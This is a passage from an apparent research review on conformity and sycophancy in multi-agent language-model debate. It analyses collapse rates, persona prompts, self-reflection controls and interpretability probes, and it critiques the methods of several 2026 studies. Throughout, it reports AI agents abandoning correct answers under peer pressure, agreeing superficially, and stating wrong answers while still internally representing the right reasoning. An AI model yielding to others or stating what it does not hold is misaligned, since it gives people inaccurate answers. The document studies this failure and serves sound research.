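The collapse rates and accuracies in the table also allow a rough estimate of how many questions began in positive disagreement. With a judge, the Qwen pair's collapse rate fell by 40.4 points and its accuracy rose by 3.0. If the whole gain came from these questions, they made up about 3.0/40.4, or 7.5%, of the test. The same calculation gives about 12% for the mixed pair, which makes sense because different models should disagree more often at the start. The 82% collapse rate for two Qwen agents was therefore probably measured on about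 one question in thirteen.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of debate. Yao and colleagues compare debates with a single agent, but not with a majority vote of the starting answers, so a three-agent debate may beat one agent only because it starts with three answers. They also have no self-reflection control to show how many agents would have changed their answers without debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, add that the study lacks a control for the effect of longer prompts.

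### Stubborn agents also raise the collapse rate

Suppose two agents disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. They can fail to reach positive agreement on a question because the correct agent gives in or because neither agent does. The collapse rate counts both outcomes the same way.

| How the agents behave | End in correct agreement | End in wrong agreement | Stay divided | Collapse rate |
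|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever moves | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| The right agent persuades the other half the time and gives in the other half | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Each always copies the other's last answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The completely stubborn pair gets the worst possible collapse rate without any sycophancy. The pair that always copies gets the same rate because both agents update at once, each copying the other's previous answer, so they swap answers every round and never agree.

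A collapse rate of 82% could therefore mean that wrong answers won more than four times as often as right ones, or that many pairs stayed divided. The negative agreement rate distinguishes these cases because it is 0% for the stubborn pair and 100% for the pair that always copies. It is the better measure of how readily an agent yields, but it does not show why the agent yields.

Much of the 40-point drop in the collapse rate with a judge may come from breaking ties. A pair without a judge can end divided, but a judge has to choose. If the agents never changed their answers and the judge picked between them at random, the collapse rate would fall from 100% to 50% without any better reasoning. The judges probably did better than chance, since the observed rates of 41.27% and 35.51% are below 50% even though both agents had already settled on a wrong answer in some debates. A third agent also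 breaks ties, which may partly explain why trios did better than pairs.

With three agents, a debate can also count as a collapse without making the group's answer worse. This happens when one agent starts out right, the other two share a wrong answer, and the debate ends in a wrong answer. A simple majority vote before the debate would have failed too.

### Does sycophancy explain the harmful flips?

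Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.902 between agents' negative agreement rates and sycophancy scores across the CommonsenseQA settings. For judges, the correlation between collapse rate and sycophancy score was 0.639. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents that drop correct answers tend to do so by agreeing superficially, and that judges fail partly because they copy a debater.

The first correlation is very high, but the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini reads the same dialogue in which the harmful flips occur and is instructed to look for changed answers. Suppose a rater ignored the reasoning and gave 80 to every reply that switched to a peer's answer and 20 to every other reply. An agent that switched in 10% of its replies would average 26, and one that switched in half would average 50. The average score would correlate perfectly with the rate of switching, and closely with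 harmful flips as long as agents that switched more often also made more of them. A real rater does better than this, but the correlation can't show how much better.

The correlation also compares settings, not individual replies, and covers only seven combinations of two models. Llama agents scored higher on sycophancy and their debates collapsed more often, so much of the pattern could come from a general difference between Llama and Qwen.

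The rater isn't given the correct answer either, so an agent that briefly accepts a peer's correct solution can score as high as one that briefly accepts a wrong solution. The 100-word limit also leaves little room to show independent work. A more direct test would compare the scores of replies that abandon a right answer with those of replies that abandon a wrong one. If sycophancy in particular drives harmful flips, replies that abandon a right answer should score clearly higher.

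The sycophancy score for judges has a separate problem, because it depends entirely on whether the rater finds the judge's brief explanation independent enough. The prompt requires the judge to select one agent's answer, so that choice can't be a sign of sycophancy.

A model can rate agreement in debates fairly reliably. Qian had a second model repeat the ratings on 50 replies, and it matched the first on 44. Qian also checked the ratings personally and agreed with 43. The rater did worse on intermediate cases. When an agent reported only qualified agreement, it rated the reply as strong agreement about a fifth to a quarter of the time. But Qian's rater only had to judge how much agreement a reply expressed, whereas GPT-5-mini had to judge whether the agreement came from independent reasoning, which a reply may not reveal at all.

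### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues also tried to control sycophancy, because correlations can't show whether changing an agent's sycophancy would change the result. They wrote eight system prompts, which are standing instructions given to a model before the conversation. At level 1, the agent should put accuracy and honesty first, even when that means disagreeing. At level 4, it should be supportive and considerate while maintaining "reasonable accuracy". At level 8, it should please the other agents even if that means sacrificing factual accuracy. The researchers call agents at the low end troublemakers and those at the high end peacemakers. Level 0 means the agent has no such instruction.

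They then tried every combination of the nine settings per agent, which gives 45 distinct combinations for a pair of identical models and 81 for a mixed pair. The table gives CommonsenseQA accuracy in percent.

| Pair | Worst combination | No persona | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 81.98 | 83.62 | 83.87 |
| Qwen and Llama | 78.95 | 81.00 | 82.06 |

Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers. More sycophancy generally lowered accuracy, but the best of all 45 combinations beat the pair with no persona by only a quarter of a percentage point. The percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,221, the size of CommonsenseQA's public validation set. If the agents were tested on that set, the best combination got three more questions right than the pair with no persona.

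Picking the best of 45 or 81 results also favors results that were high by chance. With 1,221 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points. Comparisons are more precise because every combination was tested on the same questions, but a one-point gain for the best of 81 combinations is still weak evidence that its personas are better. The effect was larger on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations differed by 5.9 points for Llama and Qwen.

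Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, since the best groups were usually low in sycophancy overall but included some peacemakers. One Llama and two Qwen agents, for example, did best on CommonsenseQA with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But the mixed pair in the table did best when both agents were troublemakers. The results are stronger evidence against using only peacemakers than for any particular mix.

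The personas also change more than sycophancy. The low-level prompts call for accuracy and the high-level prompts explicitly permit inaccuracy, so an agent at level 8 might do worse because its instructions allow it to. A cleaner test would vary how agreeable the agent is toward its peers while always instructing it to give the most accurate answer. The name "troublemaker" is misleading, because the level 1 prompt contains no instruction to pick fights.

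The same eight levels had little effect on judges. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed at roughly 86% to 87% for a Llama and Qwen pair and for one Llama with two Qwen agents, and Qwen judges usually did slightly better than Llama judges. Yao and colleagues conclude that a fixed, moderate level is good enough. One likely reason for the small effect is that the judge's persona can matter only when the agents still disagree. Even then, a judge told to please the other agents can't please all of them, and the instruction gives it no reason to favor the wrong answer.

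### Early collapses and later echoes

Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose as the debate went on. They interpret this as agents becoming less willing to defend correct positions, and suggest stopping after two or three exchanges.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran debates among three copies of one model on MMLU-Pro and recorded the round in which groups went wrong. They counted a collapse only when a correct majority among the starting answers became a wrong majority by the end. Of 253 collapses in 6,925 debates, 149 began in round 1, 47 in round 2 and 57 in round 3, so a two-round limit would have come too late to prevent most of them.

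These findings can both be true. Once an agent has switched, it may repeat the shared answer for the rest of the debate, and each repetition can look like sycophancy without reducing accuracy further. Agents that agreed all along also have less to add as the debate continues. A rising sycophancy score late in a debate may therefore partly reflect earlier switches and ordinary repetition, although the two studies use different models and define collapse differently.

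### Counting corrections as well as collapses

Li and colleagues sort debates by whether the majority was right at the start and at the end. They use fixed rules to read each answer, without a language model as rater. These results come from debates between three copies of GLM-4.6, an open model, on 200 questions.

| | Majority right at the end | Majority wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right at the start | 146 | 6 |
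| Majority wrong at the start | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the result changed on 11 questions, with six going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. A collapse rate would have counted only the six that went from right to wrong.

How often agents revise their answers is also not a good guide to how often groups lose a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 70.5% and 72.6%, but Llama groups lost 8.46% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.15% for Sonnet groups. Sonnet's revisions were more often toward the correct answer or later reversed.

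Because this approach starts from the initial majority, it also provides the comparison with voting that Yao and colleagues left out. In 6,525 debates among open models, there were 804 corrections and 251 collapses, so debate beat the initial vote by about 8.5 percentage points. That is a much better result for debate than in most of the previous section's experiments. Some of the gain may come from ties, which Li and colleagues broke alphabetically. Ties made up about 10% of the majority counts in one published part of the data, and when three agents give three different answers, a "correction" may only replace an arbitrary choice with a real majority.

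A later set of their experiments left ties undecided and included Qwen3-32B, the model that Yao and colleagues used, but with its reasoning mode on. Debate raised its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions from 75.4% to 76.3%. Among debates that began with a majority, 9 collapsed and 7 were corrections, so the gain must have come from the 34 questions that began without one.

A table of agents' initial and final answers can separate harmful changes from helpful ones, but it doesn't show what caused them. A group that settles on a wrong answer because its agents tend to agree with each other looks the same in the table as one that does so because a wrong argument was convincing.

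### Measuring how agents influence one another

In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measure how positions move during a debate, because correctness can't be used as a measure when a question has no accepted answer. In their main experiments at Virginia Tech, they simulated discussions of city planning, with agents based on interviews with Miami stakeholders, and political debates among agents playing US senators. In each round, an agent gives its stance on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model rates the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 1.

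They use four measures of the process.

- Engagement is the average size of a stance change, multiplied by the quality of the reasoning behind it.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves closer to the others' previous average, again weighted by the quality of its reasoning.
- Influence asymmetry is high when other agents keep moving toward the same one or two agents.
- Balance is high when disagreement shrinks gradually, and low when it vanishes in one round or keeps rising and falling.

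For influence, each agent gets credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous stance. If *p* is each agent's share of the total credit and *A* is the number of agents, then

asymmetry = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *A*

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the credit is spread. The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.

The formula for balance is

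balance = (1 − largest one-round fall in spread / total fall in spread) × (1 − reversals / (*T* − 2))

where the spread is the standard deviation of the stances, a reversal is a change between shrinking and growing disagreement, and *T* is the number of rounds. Pitre and colleagues count the starting answers as round 1. They also add a tiny constant to the total fall so that the formula never divides by zero.

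Suppose three agents discuss a ban on building near the coast. Two hold a stance of 1 throughout. The third starts at −1, moves to 0 in round 2 and stays there in round 3. If all reasoning is rated 0.8, engagement is 0.8 × 1/(3 × 2), or 0.13, because only one of six possible moves happened. The two agents who didn't move share the influence equally, which gives an asymmetry of about 0.37. Both get full credit for the change, even if only one of them persuaded the third agent.

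The balance of this debate is practically 0, since all the movement came in one round. If the third agent had moved to a stance of 1 in round 3, the balance would be 0.5. If nobody had moved, it would be 1, because nothing collapsed or reversed. A high balance therefore means little unless engagement is also reasonably high. The measure also penalizes an agent for recognizing a decisive argument immediately, which would be a fault in a discussion of values but is what one wants in the coat example.

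To test the measures, Pitre and colleagues instructed GPT-4o agents to misbehave in particular ways during the political debates. The table shows how much each measure fell, as a share of its normal value. The third measure is reversed, so a fall means influence became less even.

| Induced behavior | Engagement | Responsiveness | Evenness of influence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to change position | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
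| Agreeing without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| One agent dominating | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Flipping back and forth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

None of the measures here is specific to sycophancy. Engagement falls most under both sycophancy and stubbornness, which are almost opposites. The two differ mainly in evenness of influence, which falls by 0.42 under sycophancy and hardly at all under stubbornness. This pattern could help identify sycophancy if it also appears when agents haven't been told to behave so blatantly.

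Sycophantic agents score lower on engagement, even though they change their stances, because the rater judges their reasoning to be poor. These measures therefore share a weakness with Yao and colleagues' sycophancy score. An agent that gives in to its peers and then justifies the change well would look engaged and responsive.

The measures agreed moderately well with human judgment. For each subject, annotators compared 60 pairs of debates and chose the one with better deliberation. The combined process measures matched their choice 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a language model judging the debates directly and 51% to 57% for a measure based on whether the agents reached consensus. Guessing would give 50%. However, the comparison favors the process measures because annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the qualities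 these measures were designed to capture.

Pitre and colleagues also tested 100 MMLU-Pro questions, giving agents roles such as skeptic and verifier. The average process score correlated with correct answers at 0.52 to 0.57. When the initial majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered in 74% of cases and groups with low scores in 40%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring itself, because engagement on multiple-choice questions is measured by counting changes of answer, and a wrong majority can't recover unless an agent changes its answer. Accuracy leveled off or fell at very high process scores, so more changes of answer and more even influence weren't always better.

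Two further outcome measures are stability, the share of agents that would gain nothing by changing their final answer, and welfare, how much better off the agents are than at the start. On multiple-choice questions, both depend on how many peers share an agent's answer. A group that unanimously adopts a wrong answer is therefore perfectly stable, and its welfare rises because its members now agree. In the political debates, groups built from one model scored higher than mixed groups on stability (0.94 against 0.78) and welfare (0.56 against 0.35), but lower on balance (0.12 against 0.20). High stability and welfare with low balance may be a sign that the agents agreed too quickly.

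## Telling conformity from correction and from plain instability

When an agent changes its answer in a debate, it may be following its peers or correcting a mistake. It may also be unstable, meaning it would have changed its answer if someone had just asked again. Yao and colleagues' measures can't distinguish these cases.

### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn and colleagues counted such changes in debates among three small models from different developers, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had ten groups of three agents debate for two rounds on CommonsenseQA, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and school word problems. For each test, they drew 100 questions at random and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after debate, in percent, for seven of the groups.

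| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
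| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 cases and rose in nine, and six of the nine rises were on word problems. Most of the standard errors are between one and three points, so the small changes mean little. The 12-point drop for the group of one Llama and two Mistral agents is well outside that range. The group of three Mistral agents ended its MMLU debates at 24.4% accuracy, no better than guessing among four options.

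Agents that changed their answers made more harmful flips than corrections. That comparison depends partly on their initial accuracy, since agents that start mostly right have more right answers to lose. Suppose an agent starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then loses 10% of the right ones and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. It makes eight harmful flips and only four corrections, even though it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it loses right ones.

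Harmful flips were most common when no peer shared the agent's right answer, and became rarer as more peers did. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but question difficulty may also play a part, as in Wu and colleagues' puzzles.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to counter sycophancy. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when paid for being right, so Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and that their goal was to maximize the total. Harmful flips didn't become clearly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

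This is weak evidence against sycophancy as a cause. No agent earned anything, and an agent that aims only at accuracy may still switch if it treats the agreement of two peers as evidence. Wynn and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failures. Their study also had no control condition for self-reflection.

### How often agents change their answers alone

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added that control. They gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of them, even at the setting that makes output most repeatable. Excluding eight questions with missing data left 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, each pairing one copy with one question.

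In every case, the researchers had the agent answer again under three conditions, in separate calls that all began from the same starting answer. This let them compare what the same agent did with and without peers.

| Condition | What the agent saw of its peers | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Nothing | 36.98% |
| Stance only | Their answers | 46.85% |
| Full reasoning | Their answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

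Half the agents changed their answers when they could see a peer's response, but more than a third changed in the self-reflection control, where they saw none. The first figure alone would therefore overstate peer influence. Of the 2,436 changes in the stance-only condition, 1,342 came from agents that had also changed in the control, though not always to the same answer.

The 36.98% covers only questions on which the agents had disagreed, so it isn't a general rate of instability. How often agents change their answers also depends on the wording of the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A researcher who asks agents to answer again in the control but to reconsider in the debate would therefore overstate the effect of peers.

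In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer in the control. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer when it saw bare stances. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity.

A single control call can't remove all the instability. Suppose an agent picks between two options with equal probability each time. Half the time it keeps its starting answer in the control by chance, and in half of those cases it then switches in the stance-only condition, even if it ignores its peers. If a peer holds the other option, the switch counts as conformity. Repeating the control would show how many of the 960 cases are of this kind. The measure can also miss conformity, because it leaves out every agent that changed in the control, including any that would have followed its peers.

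### The same readiness to switch corrects and harms

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 were corrections, 295 were harmful flips and 316 were switches from one wrong answer to another. Following peers therefore did slightly more good than harm in this experiment. Agents that changed their answers with no peer in view did better, with 727 corrections and 452 harmful flips.

In 891 of the 1,811 cases where an agent started wrong and kept its answer in the control, no peer had the right answer, so the agent could not have corrected itself by copying. In only 205 cases did a majority of peers have the right answer. A fair comparison of harm and correction therefore has to exclude wrong agents that had no right peer and account for how many peers backed each agent's starting answer.

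| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Stances: right agent adopts a wrong answer | Stances: wrong agent adopts the right answer | Reasoning: right agent adopts a wrong answer | Reasoning: wrong agent adopts the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

Isolated agents switch most, as Wynn and colleagues found, but this is true whether they are right or wrong. At the same level of support, wrong agents usually adopt the right answer more often than right agents adopt a wrong one. Averaged over the four levels of support, the rates after seeing stances were 33.1% for wrong agents and 24.4% for right agents.

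These agents saw no arguments, so some may have recognized the right option once a peer named it, or they may have held their wrong answers less firmly. The exception was when only one agent had the right answer. That agent abandoned it in 94 of 98 cases after reading its peers' reasoning.

Hao and colleagues then controlled what the peers said on 250 questions. For each question, they chose one agent that had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the control condition, and showed that agent four peers' answers without the reasoning. The agents' accuracy depended heavily on how many of the four peers were right.

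| Right peers out of four | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single right peer helped little when three others shared a wrong answer. Three right peers helped in most cases, even though none of the peers gave reasons. An agent that adopts a right answer because three peers hold it is both conforming and correcting itself, so the two categories overlap. The agents here behaved roughly like those in the martingale model, which count votes.

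The 5.6% in the first row also shows some remaining instability. In 14 cases, an agent that had kept its wrong answer in the control switched to the right answer even though none of its peers had given it. Seeing disagreement may have prompted the agent to think again, or it may have just answered differently this time.

Reading their peers' reasoning did not make the agents much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer in the control and when it saw only its peers' stances, but switched after reading their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 were corrections, 166 were harmful flips from a correct answer to a wrong one, and 175 went from one wrong answer to another.

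### Individual gains that disappear in the vote

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 36.88% at the start, 42.17% after self-reflection and 45.87% after debate with full reasoning. Debate therefore improved the average agent more than self-reflection did, but it had no such advantage in the majority vote over all 4,900 questions. Debate also uses extra tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write.

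| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on starting answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after self-reflection | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing stances | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after full reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate appears to add 1.1 points over a vote on the starting answers. Self-reflection adds the same amount, so the gain came with a second attempt and didn't require peers. Full debate used 57% more tokens than self-reflection for the same result. 107 group answers were wrong after self-reflection but right after debate, and the reverse was true of 107 others.

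An agent raises individual accuracy without changing the group's answer when it joins a majority that was already right, or when it corrects itself while most of its group stays wrong. The result covers a single round among identical agents. Its margin of error is about 0.6 points either way, so debate could still help or hurt slightly.

### Differences between models

The rate of instability varies widely between models. Hao and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro experiment with two other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers without seeing its peers' stances, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' stances, it changed only 47.83%. Without a control, researchers would have attributed that entire 47.83% to peer influence.

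Among the stable cases, DeepSeek agents adopted a peer's answer about 22% of the time and Qwen agents about 39%. Corrections and harmful flips were nearly equal, at 40 and 39 for DeepSeek and 39 and 37 for Qwen. The small excess of corrections over harmful flips among GPT-4o agents may therefore not hold generally.

The three models also differed in which messages changed their answers. In another experiment, a single peer gave a wrong answer to an agent whose prompt presented the right answer as the agent's own. The peer either just stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, or gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

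| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific wrong argument was the most persuasive for every model. Compared with a bare assertion, empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely, so text that merely looks like an argument seems to sway only some models. The switching rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving way. The texts also differed in length, and the right answer in the prompt matched the agent's real starting answer in only 253 of 500 cases.

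Knowing which agents will switch isn't enough to fix the problem. Hao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the agents' starting answers which of them would switch to a peer's answer. Given one agent that switched and one that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to switch about 80% of the time, but only 66% of the time for harmful switches.

The researchers then gave the fifth of agents most likely to switch a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, harmful flips fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy showed no detectable gain and may have fallen slightly. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points among high-risk agents when the researchers used the answer key to select those that were right and stable. Encouraging independence helps if an agent is right, but a real system has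 no answer key to identify those agents.

### Unrelated reasoning as a control

A debate also gives agents much more text to read, and long prompts can disturb a model whatever they contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with groups of ten copies of a small model, each of which gave an answer and then revised it twice. In the debate condition, the agents read the reasoning of nine peers before revising. In the self-correction condition, they got the same request to revise but no peer responses, and in the noise condition, they read reasoning about entirely different problems.

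The two tests are GSM-Hard, which consists of school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote in percent.

| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
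| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate didn't beat self-correction in any of these six comparisons. The results for Llama are within the margin of error. Every row except Qwen on GSM-Hard is based on only 100 questions, which the researchers ran three times.

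Harmful flips among the Qwen agents on GSM-Hard had little to do with peers. From one round to the next, agents lost 6.9% of their right answers in debate, 6.2% when revising alone and 7.1% after reading about unrelated problems. Peers did increase agreement, since 83.5% of agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. That extra agreement must have come mostly from agents that started a round with a wrong answer.

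Ministral's agents gave up 70% of their right answers when debating GSM-Hard, but conformity doesn't seem to be the main cause. They agreed with each other less in debate than when they worked alone, 42.3% compared with 55.2%. Debate trailed self-correction by 27.6 points, and 17 of those points appeared even when the agents read unrelated reasoning, so the length or distraction of the added text seems to explain more than half of the loss. The control isn't perfect, because the unrelated solutions were coherent mathematics and may have served as useful examples, as Qwen's higher score with them suggests.

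Bertalanič and Fortuna nevertheless attribute much of the failure to sycophancy, reporting rates of up to 85.5% for the three small models. They define the rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. In two of their additional experiments, however, they count every agent whose answer matches the most common one, even if the agent never changed its answer. The main figures seem to be counted the same way, because on four-option questions, agents that read about unrelated problems had a rate of around 25%, about what we would expect if letters matched by chance.

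In their test of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, only 2.2% to 6.1% of the agents' answers changed from one round to the next, but the sycophancy rate was 93.8% to 97.4%. Most of these agents agreed from the start. Debate seemed to help this model on MMLU-Hard, where it scored 90.0% after debate, compared with 87.0% after self-correction and 86.0% for a vote on the starting answers. The advantage is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that results for older small models apply to newer ones.

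### What an agent still represents after it yields

Controls like these show how often peers change an agent's answer, but not whether an agent that yields has been convinced. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence on this question inside four open models.

Ni and Zou used questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, a model must first identify Spain, the unmentioned link that they call the bridge. After the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Ni and Zou wanted to know whether an agent that switched to Rome still represented Spain.

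A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adds to an internal state, which the last layer uses to pick the next word. The Jacobian lens translates the state at an earlier layer into words the model is close to producing. Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens in the model's vocabulary, then subtracted how often an unrelated name was. A score of 1 would mean that the bridge was always in the top 100 and the unrelated name never was. They chose the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data.

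| Model | Gave in | Bridge score of those agents | Gave in with own answer hidden | Bridge score of those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still clearly represented their original bridge, a step toward the right answer. With the agent's earlier answer hidden, all four models did, so they must have been able to work out the bridge from the question alone, and they did so while stating the wrong answer.

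Ni and Zou tested whether that step could still influence the answer by strengthening the bridge in the internal state of agents that had given in. The original answer then became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. They picked the best strength after seeing the results, so this result is more tentative than the main finding.

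This doesn't show that the agents privately believed the right answer. A model may work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain whenever it reads the question, whatever it then says. A low score also doesn't mean that an agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer regardless of their beliefs, the bridge almost disappeared in three of the models. When copies of each model debated freely, a first-round vote on the answers read from their internal states was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers.

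The scope is also narrow. Each model had learned only 3% to 9% of the available facts well enough for them to be used. Agents running on three of the models never conformed on questions about capital cities, so nearly all the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

Hiding the agent's earlier answer raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, with the model and peers unchanged. Seeing its own answer seems to have anchored the agent, much as Qian found in debates about survey questions. Llama, however, gave in less often when its answer was hidden. How readily a model conforms therefore depends a good deal on what the protocol shows it.

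### Models without training on human feedback

Sycophancy toward users has a well-known suspected cause in training on human feedback, and researchers have often extended that explanation to debates. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested it by comparing tuned models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

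They mainly tested the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with a probability above 80%, and had three other models write arguments for a wrong answer to each. The prompt ended partway through a sentence that was to state the correct answer, so the model had to supply a letter immediately. The yield is the share of questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

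| What the tuned Llama model read | Yield |
|---|---|
| Arguments from three named models and a line saying that they agree | 75.75% |
| The same text, marked as the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% |
| Three unnamed arguments without a line saying that they agree | 35.75% |
| Three unnamed arguments with that line | 81.00% |
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44.00% |
| One sentence stating the wrong answer, with no arguments | 64.00% |

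Naming the peers did not increase the effect, but stating that they agreed more than doubled it. However, a single unattributed sentence changed the model's answer on nearly two thirds of the questions. Much of what looks like peer pressure could therefore be a response to any confident statement in the prompt.

Kumarappan and Mujoo then compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen under three kinds of pressure, using only questions that both versions could answer correctly. The base version yielded at least as often as the tuned version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, both involving Mistral, the tuned version yielded more often. When the peers' text appeared as Qwen's own earlier replies, the base version yielded on 92.0% of questions and the tuned version on 37.9%.

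To find where in the model the change happens, the researchers used activation patching. They recorded the tuned Llama model's internal state as it answered without peers, then copied that state into a run with peers, one layer at a time. If the right answer returned, the peers' text must have had its effect by that layer. Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 of 32 did nothing. Copying it began to help at layer 14, and from layer 18 onward it restored almost 97% of the lost probability of the right answer. The change came through attention, the part of the model that carries information from one place in the text to another. Mistral showed the same pattern.

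This shows where the peers' answer replaces the agent's own, but it doesn't identify a mechanism specific to sycophancy. An agent that rightly accepted a correction would also have to carry information from its peers' text to its own answer, and might use the same layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't compare harmful flips with corrections in this way.

The yield is also an indirect measure. The researchers calculated it by checking whether the model's internal state at layer 25 was closer to states typical of the wrong letter or of the right one. When they dropped the unfinished sentence and adjusted the measure, the yield under four unanimous wrong peers fell from 80.25% to 68.00%. With more data for the adjustment, it fell to 49.25%, while the yield with four right peers, which should be near zero, rose to 38.50%. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the broad comparisons.

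Even so, training for agreeableness is probably not the whole cause, because base models, which haven't learned from human preferences, can also adopt their peers' wrong answers. In most of these comparisons, further training made the model more resistant. Tuning usually includes training on example answers as well as human feedback, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback. Kumarappan and Mujoo also cite a formal analysis in which human feedback amplifies a tendency the base model already has, which could be what happened with Mistral.

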